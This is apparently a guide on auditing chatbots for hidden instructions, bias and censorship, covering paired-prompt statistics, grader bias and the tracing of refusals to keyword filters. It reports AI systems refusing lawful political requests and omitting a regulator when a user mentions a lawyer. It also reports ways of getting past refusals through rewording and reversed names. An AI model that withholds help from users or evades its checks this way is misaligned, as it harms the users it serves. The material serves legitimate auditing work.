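The first pair left the chatbot free to suggest something else, such as a payment plan. In this pair, the customer asks directly for an outside body, so if the chatbot leaves out the regulator only when the customer mentions a lawyer, an innocent reason would be harder to find.

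### What to score

Larkmoor's auditor only has to check each answer for one fact, but testing for other suspected behaviors requires different scores. An auditor can count refusals, caveats or words, record which product the model recommends, or run the same tests on code the model wrote for two different customers. The auditor should choose the score before seeing the answers, because two long answers will nearly always differ in some way that looks meaningful afterwards.

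Anthropic combined several scores in a large political evaluation, which it published in November 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, built from 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or assessing evidence. The two prompts in a pair came from opposing political perspectives, for example on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

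- *Even-handedness*: whether the two answers were similarly helpful, including in their evidence and persuasiveness.
- *Opposing perspectives*: how far each answer acknowledged counterarguments and uncertainty.
- *Refusals*: whether each answer did what the user had asked, regardless of any caveats.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description published with the data, describes scoring even-handedness by asking a grader whether the first response was better, the second was better or the two were similar. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similar" a probability above one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%)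 and Llama 4 (31%). Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected the figure eleven days later. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, so these scores reflect both training and instructions. Someone looking for hidden instructions would want each model's score with and without its prompt.

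The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that fails on 6% of pairs might favour the left in all of them or each side in half of them. To get *D* from the same grades, an auditor would count +1 when the first side gets the better answer, −1 when the second side does and 0 otherwise. Amayuelas and colleagues recorded which side got the better answer when they applied Anthropic's grading instructions to their own passages. The models gave the better answer to the side in favour of a policy in 13.4% of pairs and to the side against it in 1.2%, so *D* was about 0.12. The failures were most common on gender, immigration and climate change. This *D* doesn't correspond to one political direction, because what counted as "in favour" depended on the topic. Models may also find it easier to argue for something than against it.

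### When graders disagree

Since a Claude model had graded other Claude models, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade part of the data as well. The two graders agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. However, most pairs were even-handed, so two graders could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55, which implies a chance agreement of about 82%. The graders were therefore only moderately consistent about which pairs were uneven, which are the pairs that matter to an auditor.

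The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but only remarked that the issue was complex, or when one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar disagreement a year later. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash judged 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini 97.2%. The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11. They thought GPT-5.4-mini was treating any substantial text as compliance, even when the answer listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one.

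A grader's general strictness matters less if the auditor only compares scores from the same grader. In the *Poli-Bias* study, a second grader, GLM-4.7, scored every model at least 1.5 points worse than Claude did. The two graders' scores still led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons, because subtracting one score from another by the same grader cancels any constant difference in strictness.

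Subtraction does not help if the grader favours one side. Cohere's Command-A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders in the *Clash of Languages* study did. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from Claude, the overall scores barely changed, but the share of pairs in which Claude judged Israel to be the better-treated country fell from 78% to 50%. They could not tell whether Claude had been biased or had made legitimate use of what it knew about the countries. An auditor should at least use a grader made by a different company from the one that made the audited model, and grade some of the answers with the names hidden.

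### Scoring answers one at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded each answer on its own, on a scale from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

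This method can catch faults that a comparison would miss. A model that inflames liberals and conservatives equally has a *D* of zero but would do badly on OpenAI's test. The method also works for questions with no obvious opposite, such as "Are young moms happy?" But OpenAI's five questions on a topic are not matched. The charged liberal question about the border asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military. If the answers differ, the cause could be either the user's politics or the difference between the questions.

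OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. Of those earlier models, o3 scored worst, at 0.138. The models strayed further from objectivity on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias, but it noted that this is partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. We can therefore infer very little from this figure about how the model treats people who do ask them.

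### Newer results

The models in both of these evaluations are now out of date. In Anthropic's *election safeguards update*, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on political bias. Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, ran Anthropic's pairs on other companies' models in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the model, because Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the grader and Anthropic had used Claude.

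The same models did much worse on a stricter score from Phan and colleagues, *Sentiment Consistency*. It measures whether a model uses the same rhetoric about both sides, based on a list of 38 techniques such as selective examples and one-sided scepticism. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. For example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of Christianity's harms when asked to criticise that religion, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and attributed the harms mainly to particular governments, movements and interpretations. Counting refusals would have missed most of that difference.

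Phan and colleagues added a second score because a model can do well on the first by being equally vague about everything. The second score, misleadingly named *Helpfulness Consistency*, averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so a model that helps one side fully and the other not at all gets the same 50% as one that half-helps both. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would have to compare the two sides' scores before averaging them.

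Phan and colleagues used both scores to test the even-handedness passage that Anthropic publishes as part of Claude's system prompt. Adding the passage made Claude's rhetoric more consistent but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount. The average of the two scores barely changed, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed an instruction that was affecting Claude's answers.

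### Arguing both sides and choosing one

A model can write equally good essays for both sides of a dispute and still pick the same side whenever it has to choose. Phan and colleagues tested models' choices separately by having them choose between American policy proposals and comparing the results with US politicians' positions. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat opposing sides consistently, which raised its score on Anthropic's pairs from 82% to 98%. Its policy choices became more centrist but stayed in the same general range.

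Forced choices can reveal a bias that doesn't show in a chatbot's descriptions. The travel chatbot from the first section could describe two airlines evenly and still recommend its deployer's partner every time, so an auditor would have to ask it which one to book. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that making models agree or disagree with short statements brings out latent tendencies, but that users are affected by how well the models compensate for those tendencies in realistic conversations. This is a reasonable objection to forced choices when people mostly use a chatbot to explain arguments or draft essays, but a much weaker one when they ask it for recommendations.

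## How many samples, and when a difference is real

The 50-point gap imagined for Larkmoor's chatbot would be easy to detect. Suppose the auditor sends 200 pairs of messages, each with a sister version and a lawyer version, and finds a smaller gap. The chatbot names the regulator in both versions of 124 pairs and in neither version of 30. In 34 pairs it leaves the regulator out only in the lawyer version, and in 12 only in the sister version.

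The omission rate is 32% for lawyers (64 of 200) and 21% for sisters (42 of 200), so *D* is 11 percentage points. Some pairs would disagree even if the auditor sent the sister messages twice, so the auditor has to work out whether chance could easily produce an 11-point gap. People who test AI models often skip this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

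### Testing the 11 points

The 154 pairs with matching answers reveal nothing about which customers do worse. If the word "lawyer" made no difference, each of the other 46 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, also called the exact McNemar test, gives the probability that 46 tosses split 34 to 12 or more unevenly, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × [C(46, 0) + C(46, 1) + … + C(46, 12)] / 2⁴⁶ ≈ 0.0016.

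C(46, *k*) is the number of ways to get *k* heads in 46 tosses. An even-handed chatbot would produce a split like this about once in 600 audits.

The auditor also wants to know how large the gap might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the differences within pairs. Each pair here scores +1, −1 or 0, and the standard error is

√[(46/200 − 0.11²) / 200] ≈ 0.033.

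The 95% interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.033, or about 4.5 to 17.5 points. An auditor who treated the answers as two separate groups of 200 would get a wider interval, 2.4 to 19.6. For audits with 15 to 100 pairs, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary pair in each direction before the calculation. With 200 pairs, it gives nearly the same interval, 4.3 to 17.4.

### The best of forty comparisons

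Now suppose the auditor had tried eight words, including "lawyer", "accountant" and "journalist", and scored five things for each, such as whether the chatbot named the regulator or offered a refund. That makes 40 comparisons, and the lawyer result had the smallest *p*. Even if Larkmoor's chatbot treated everyone alike, 40 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result 87% of the time.

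The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and 0.0016 fails.

It fails only narrowly, and it passes under another respectable test. For a single yes-or-no comparison in a small sample, Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version of the paired test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split that occurred. That gives a p-value of 0.0011. An auditor who sees both results before choosing a test can therefore choose the verdict.

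Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which is very strict for someone screening many possible trigger words. An auditor can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. In the usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, the auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The auditor then finds the largest *p*-value that meets its threshold and reports it together with all the smaller ones. If Larkmoor's three smallest values were 0.0016, 0.0021 and 0.0034, the first would miss its threshold of 0.00125, but the third would meet its threshold of 0.00375, so the auditor would report all three. If 0.0016 were the only small value, it would fail, as it does under Bonferroni. Kline and colleagues limited the same rate in their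 study of large employers, so they could expect about one false alarm among their 23 firms.

The 40 comparisons also overlap because the auditor uses the same sister messages in many of them, and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when results are correlated. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo suggests the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the overlap.

Collecting new data is a better check than any correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor writes fresh pairs, declares in advance that the only test will be whether mentioning a lawyer makes the chatbot omit the regulator, and can then use the ordinary 5% threshold. The gap will probably shrink, because the auditor chose this comparison for its large gap, which was partly due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an example. In a pilot, harmful training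 appeared to make a small model about 18 points less likely to turn down extra power or resources, but with newly written questions the drop was 12 points.

So Larkmoor's auditor might plan for a gap of 7 points and send 400 new pairs. Say that 54 go against the customer with a lawyer and 30 against the customer with a sister. The gap is 6 points, the interval is 1.5 to 10.5, and *p* is about 0.012. This *p*-value is larger than the first one, but the result is better evidence because the auditor didn't pick it out of 40. It would lose that advantage if the auditor had checked the result every 50 pairs and stopped at the first success, because each check adds another chance of a false positive.

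### Repeats and topics

Sending each message several times reduces the variance of a score, but only up to a point. Miller splits this variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's randomness. Asking each question *K* times divides only the second part by *K*. In his example, randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance, so asking each question four times halves the total, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

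If Larkmoor's variance divides the same way, collecting five answers to every message, or 2,000 in all, would narrow the interval from ±6.5 points to ±4.4. Spreading 2,000 answers over 1,000 different pairs would narrow it to ±2.9. Repeats are still useful when good pairs are scarce, but the auditor has to average the five answers to each message before computing the interval. Counting them as 1,000 independent pairs would make the result look far more certain than it is.

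Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's *temperature* to zero, which an auditor with API access could do. At temperature zero the model picks the most likely word every time, so a chatbot that otherwise names the regulator 90% of the time for sisters and 60% of the time for lawyers might name it every time for both.

Topics cause a similar problem. Suppose the 200 pairs cover 20 topics, such as outages and double billing, with ten pairs each. If the chatbot has a stock answer about double billing, those ten pairs will tend to give similar results. With *m* pairs per topic and a correlation of *r* between pairs on the same topic, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.2 the factor is 2.8, and the auditor's interval widens to roughly 0 to 22 points, which is very weak evidence of a difference. Miller reports that on one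 reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

The exact test is wrong in this case too, because it assumes 46 independent coin tosses. Instead, the auditor can toss one coin per topic to decide whether to swap the "lawyer" and "sister" labels on all ten pairs in that topic, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled data show a gap of 11 points or more. Software such as *evalci* (2026) also handles paired and clustered data. When designing an audit, it's better to have more topics with fewer pairs in each.

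Kaplan also checked the whole procedure by having 40 versions of his models answer everything twice and comparing each version with itself, where the true difference is zero. The 95% intervals for his main measure wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the expected 5%. This is reassuring because he calculated the intervals by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling) only 30 questions, and Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 items are usually too narrow. Larkmoor's auditor can run the same check by sending the sister messages twice.

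### How many pairs to send

The number of pairs depends mostly on how small a gap the auditor wants to be able to see. Let *δ* be that gap and *d* the share of pairs in which the two answers disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% threshold, the auditor needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

independent pairs. This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to yes-or-no scores, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *d* = 0.23, as in the first Larkmoor run:

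| True gap | Pairs for one planned test | Pairs if it is one of 40 tests (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 40 | about 80 |
| 5 points | about 700 | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | about 4,500 | about 9,500 |

The formula is approximate for the smallest samples, where the exact test needs a few more pairs. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

By Kaplan's rule, the smallest difference a completed audit can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points for Larkmoor's 200 pairs. If the true gap were 5 points, an audit of this size would detect it only about a third of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence in the company's favor. The auditor should report the interval whatever the result, because it shows how large the gap could still be.

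### Instructions that rarely apply

All of this assumes that the auditor's messages trigger the instruction. Suppose Larkmoor's system prompt has a special rule for customers who mention a particular court, and only one customer in a thousand does. A random sample of 200 customer messages has an 82% chance of including none of them. The auditor would need about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of including one, and would then have a single odd answer among hundreds of ordinary omissions. Averaged over all customers, the rule changes the omission rate by at most 0.1 points. Detecting a change that small would take about 1.8 million pairs by the formula above.

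If the auditor guesses that mentioning the court matters, though, six pairs can be enough. If the chatbot omits the regulator in all six prompts that mention the court and in none of the matched prompts that don't, *p* is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

Real instructions can apply only after a specific trigger. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes a note that told an AI not to cite the law behind users' right to complain once a user had mentioned a lawyer. A general sample of questions about WhatsApp would probably contain few mentions of lawyers, so auditors are better off getting candidate triggers from customers' complaints or leaked documents. They should also be cautious about what a clean general sample rules out, because a behaviour that never occurs in *n* random conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, which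 is 1.5% for 200 conversations.

### When the chatbot changes during the audit

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected unannounced changes across 189 model services checked hourly for over four months, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a two-week audit of one service has about a 3% chance of overlapping with a change. The researchers asked four of the providers about suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. All the services were APIs, where customers expect stability, so a support chatbot may change more often.

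Their check cost little because they sent only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reply. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. The method involves finding prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model will then shift how often each one appears. This works best at the lowest temperature, which outsiders can't set in a company's chat window.

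Larkmoor's auditor can use a cruder version by sending the same 20 control messages every day. If the answers change abruptly, the auditor analyses the pairs from before and after the change separately. A public changelog, such as OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), may help explain the date of the change.

Different customers may reach different models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues mention faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Results can vary a little even when the model is unchanged. Kaplan ran the same model on different servers and got results that differed by up to about 3 points. Sending the two versions of each pair close together and in random order stops such differences from favouring one version.

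Random order doesn't help if the word "lawyer" itself sends the customer to a different model. The gap is then real, but the routing may be causing it. The auditor should record any model name the app displays and look for abrupt differences in speed, length or style between the two sets of answers.

The reasoning setting can also affect whether a difference appears. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to the power-and-resources questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. An auditor should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed within each comparison, and test both settings if the product offers them.

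### Accounts and locations

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can affect an audit, and users have limited control over it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT has much more influence than its users over what goes into its memory. Many users also don't know how to avoid the effects of memory. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 of 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could carry information between conversations, but only 12 knew of features such as Memory and Temporary Chat.

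To check whether memory affects the results, an auditor can send some of the same pairs from a new account and a well-used one. If the gap between paired responses differs across the two accounts, memory should be tested in a separate experiment. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) provides a design for this: it varies what an AI agent remembers about a user, such as the user's political party, while keeping the question and the available search results the same.

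A company may serve different content in different countries, and a VPN (a service that makes a computer appear to be elsewhere) is an imperfect way to test for this. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared websites loaded through a VPN with the same sites loaded on computers in the country. In the US, the typical site made 217 network requests through the VPN and 214 on a local computer, but in India it made 375 through the VPN and 120 on a local computer. The study covered ordinary websites, not chatbots, but a chatbot that searches the web could run into the same differences. The auditor should send both versions of every pair from one place and, if a finding concerns another country, have someone there repeat the test.

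### When the grader makes more mistakes on one side

Suppose the auditor has a language model check whether each answer names the regulator. Perhaps answers to customers with lawyers are longer and more formal, so the grader misses the regulator in 10% of the lawyer answers that name it but in only 2% of the sister answers that do. If the chatbot names the regulator 80% of the time for everyone, the grader will still report a gap of 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.02), or 6.4 points. A grader that is right about 95% of the time could therefore produce more than half of the auditor's 11-point gap. A larger sample would not shrink this false gap, but would make it look more certain.

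High agreement with human graders is therefore not enough. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no scores, a biased grader with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement, still produced false positives about 37% of the time instead of 5%. In one of his demonstrations, on constructed data, scores from a grader that favored long answers showed no difference between a wordy writing assistant and a plainer one. After correction, the plainer one scored 1.43 points higher out of 25.

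The correction, *prediction-powered inference*, uses a small set of human labels to estimate the grader's error. In its simplest form,

corrected *D* = grader's *D* on all pairs + (human *D* − grader's *D*) on the labelled pairs.

If the grader finds a gap of 11 points overall, but on 60 randomly chosen pairs it finds 10 points where people find 4, the corrected gap is 11 + (4 − 10) = 5 points. The interval must also be wider to account for the small number of human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each version, covering both answers in the same randomly chosen pairs. The auditor should hide words such as "lawyer" from the labellers. Larkmoor's auditor could read all the answers, since there are only 400 short ones and one fact to check.

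Scores that call for more judgement may need several graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses a safety test in which the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Adding more test questions would not have reduced that variance. Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16% of the noise in his comparisons to the grader. The two results are compatible because Kaplan subtracted two scores from the same grader, which cancels its general strictness, and measured only how inconsistently it scored the same answers. An audit with matched pairs is closer to Kaplan's case if the grader is equally strict with both sides.

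### What to fix in writing first

Kaplan fixed the main comparison and analysis before each experiment and labelled everything he added later as exploratory. An auditor can do the same with a dated document, lodged privately with a third party if publishing it would warn the deployer. Before sending the first prompt, the auditor should write down:

- the promise or standard that calls for equal treatment, and the exact wording of the pairs
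- the score, including how to count unclear answers, refusals and error messages
- the one main comparison, the test and its threshold, and how many other comparisons there will be
- the number of topics, pairs and repeats, the smallest gap they can detect, and when to stop
- the app or API, accounts, location, settings and dates, with the order in which to send the prompts
- the daily control messages, and how large a change in their answers would split or restart the audit
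- who or what grades the answers, what the graders can't see, and how many answers people will check

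## Reading refusals and omissions

Paired prompts can test whether a word such as "lawyer" is a trigger, but the auditor first has to suspect that word. Refusals help the auditor find candidates because they are easy to notice, and the auditor can edit the message until the refusal disappears. Suppose Larkmoor's chatbot answers a long complaint with "Sorry, I can't help with that." If it answers normally once the auditor deletes the word "court", the auditor has found part of a rule. Researchers used this method on Chinese apps and search engines years before anyone tried it on chatbots.

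### Recovering lists of blocked words

*Censored Contagion* (Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata, 2020), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, examines how two Chinese apps censored news of the coronavirus. The live-streaming app YY was easier to study because it checks messages on the user's own device. It therefore has to download its list of banned terms, and the researchers decoded that file. On 31 December 2019, a day after doctors in Wuhan tried to warn the public, YY added 45 terms to the list, including "Unknown Wuhan pneumonia".

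WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, keeps its list of blocked terms on its own servers, so outsiders can see only what happens to messages. Ruan and colleagues posted news articles to a group chat from an account registered to a Canadian phone number and checked whether they reached an account registered to a Chinese number. When an article failed to arrive, the researchers sent shorter and shorter versions to find the shortest text that WeChat still blocked. Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, they found 516 blocked combinations of terms about COVID-19.

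Many of WeChat's censorship rules apply only when several terms appear in the same message, such as "Xi Jinping" and "epidemic spread". Someone who tests one word at a time would miss these rules.

A tester can find a single blocked word in a 1,000-character article with about twenty WeChat messages. The tester sends the first 500 characters, then the first 250 if those were blocked or the first 750 if they weren't, and so on. About ten messages show where the word ends, and ten more, cutting from the front, show where it begins. Blocked combinations of words take longer to find, and repeated words can mislead the tester, because deleting one copy of a blocked word doesn't unblock the message. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) describes a procedure that needs only 10.3% as many messages as the older one.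 According to Lantern's summary of the paper, the older procedure gave wrong answers in 44% of test cases, mostly because of repeated words.

It's also easy to find a real trigger and misunderstand it. In 2022, after a heated conversation between Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau, a journalist noticed that the social network Weibo was censoring searches for the English word "potato". "Little potato" is a Chinese nickname for Trudeau, and Weibo was censoring that too. But according to Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), Weibo censored the English word because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana. A search for "pottery", which contains "pot" but is unrelated to Trudeau, might have exposed the mistake.

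A list of blocked terms doesn't show who wanted them blocked. Many of the combinations of terms that WeChat blocked were neutral, such as the premier's name and title with "pneumonia", "Wuhan" and "Beijing". The South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* reported that it was unclear whether WeChat was following government directives. The researchers thought WeChat might have been censoring too much to avoid official reprimands.

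### Tracing a chatbot's refusal to its trigger

An auditor can collect a chatbot's refusals from customers' complaints and by sending it a wide range of messages, each several times.

The next step is to sort the refusals by their wording. If very different questions get exactly the same sentence, somebody probably wrote that sentence in advance or the model memorized it in training. If each refusal mentions details of the question, the model is writing a new refusal each time.

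The auditor then takes a message that reliably fails and changes one thing at a time. Suppose Larkmoor's chatbot refuses to answer a customer who wants compensation and is thinking of going to court, and the auditor gets these results:

| Change to the message | Refusals in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| "Court" deleted | 0 |
| "Compensation" deleted | 0 |
| "Court" replaced by "tribunal" | 0 |
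| "Court" replaced by "tennis court" | 20 |
| "Court" misspelled as "cuort" | 0 |
| Whole message translated into German | 0 |

This would be strong evidence of a filter that looks for two English words. A model with instructions about legal threats would have recognized one in German, and would have had little reason to refuse a message about a tennis court. If the chatbot had refused the tribunal and German versions but answered the tennis one, the refusals would seem to depend on the message's meaning. That would fit an instruction, a trained-in tendency, or a filter that uses a language model.

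Real results are often messier. Lantern's summary of *Lost in Translation*, a 2024 study of translation services in China, lists 15 ways of writing Xi Jinping's name that Tencent's service censored, including "xidada" and "jinpingxi". A simple word list can therefore catch several variants. Tencent also enforced 4 to 5% of its rules inconsistently, perhaps because its servers had different lists, so even a keyword filter can look random. Another service, Youdao, reacted to sequences that no person would have listed, such as one that began with the same character six times. According to Lantern, this suggests that Youdao also used a trained classifier.

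### What each kind of refusal suggests

Filters usually have only a few stock messages, so their refusals tend to have fixed wording, but models can learn stock messages too. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, asked a compressed version of a downloadable model about Tiananmen Square and got an apology that began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Researchers can run such models without the company's filters, so the apology must have come from the weights. The model normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but here the reasoning was blank. In a sample of 300 responses from the related model DeepSeek-R1-70B, nearly all refusals had blank reasoning, but so did many ordinary answers.

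Deletion is easier to interpret. A model can stop in the middle of a sentence, but it can't normally delete words the user has already seen. If half an answer appears and then vanishes, other software, probably an output filter, has removed it.

A sudden change of topic can have more than one cause. Rager and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 responds to a question about Tiananmen Square by suggesting a chat about "coding and logic problems instead". A model could have learned this in training, or a system prompt could have restricted it to certain subjects. If the suggested topic varies sensibly with the question, the model is probably choosing it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that some prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot propose a new topic, and that the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history.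 Software outside the model presumably erased it.

Silent omissions are the hardest to trace, because an instruction, a filter or training could cause them. An auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause by putting the sensitive term only in the question or only in the expected answer, since a filter on users' messages will miss a term that first appears in the answer. Lantern reports that Alibaba and Bing checked only the text that users wanted to translate, while Baidu and Tencent also checked the translation.

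### The names ChatGPT could not print

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, removed what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

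There were three signs of a filter outside the model. First, text was deleted and a fixed error message appeared. Second, the error appeared even when users trying to get around the block asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, as 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes. The request didn't contain the name in its normal form, so the software was probably checking the answer. Third, the API worked normally, as Willison notes. If the model had learned in training to avoid these names, it should have avoided them there too.

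OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said of David Mayer, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name," and fixed the problem for that name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered the error and that OpenAI would not explain why. Willison points out that many of the people on the list of affected names had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had reached a settlement with OpenAI after the chatbot invented lurid stories about him.

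OpenAI's statement confirmed that the outsiders were right about the filter, but they did much worse at guessing the motive. The block on the name David Mayer inspired conspiracy theories on Reddit, partly because nobody knew which David Mayer it was meant for. OpenAI said the block was a mistake.

### Political questions to Chinese and other models

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from elsewhere, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. They took the topics from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time. (The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages say little about current products.)

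Pan and Xu checked whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious in general by looking separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which these models behaved much more like the others. If training on Chinese text explained the refusals, they should have mostly disappeared in English. They became less common, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This makes deliberate restriction the most plausible main cause, although Pan and Xu say their study can't establish it.

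In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, four Chinese and four American, on political and non-political requests of similar harmfulness. Their results show why such comparisons between groups can be fragile. The refusal gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But 24% of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups produce a difference at least that large, and the difference disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded.

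Their more convincing experiment compared each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in another real country and 28.5% of those set in invented places. A model that was cautious about all such requests would have refused at similar rates everywhere. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but only pointed the user towards official channels when the request was set in China.

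The requests also varied in whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express an opinion, and in whether the user supported the government. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. The gap remained when the user supported the government, at 53.7% and 23.6%. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. An auditor who tested only criticism of the government would have misidentified the rule behind the refusals.

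When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models became more evasive. In Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals widened the gap, but it was still smaller than in English. An auditor who counted only open refusals would have overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese.

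In a separate test, automated rewording got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the requests they had initially refused in English. The software could try up to 64 versions of each request, including disguised ones. Many refusals are therefore easy to get around. This makes one misspelling that gets through weak evidence of a keyword filter, unless the responses to other similar prompts also match what a keyword filter would produce.

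### Getting a model to list its forbidden topics

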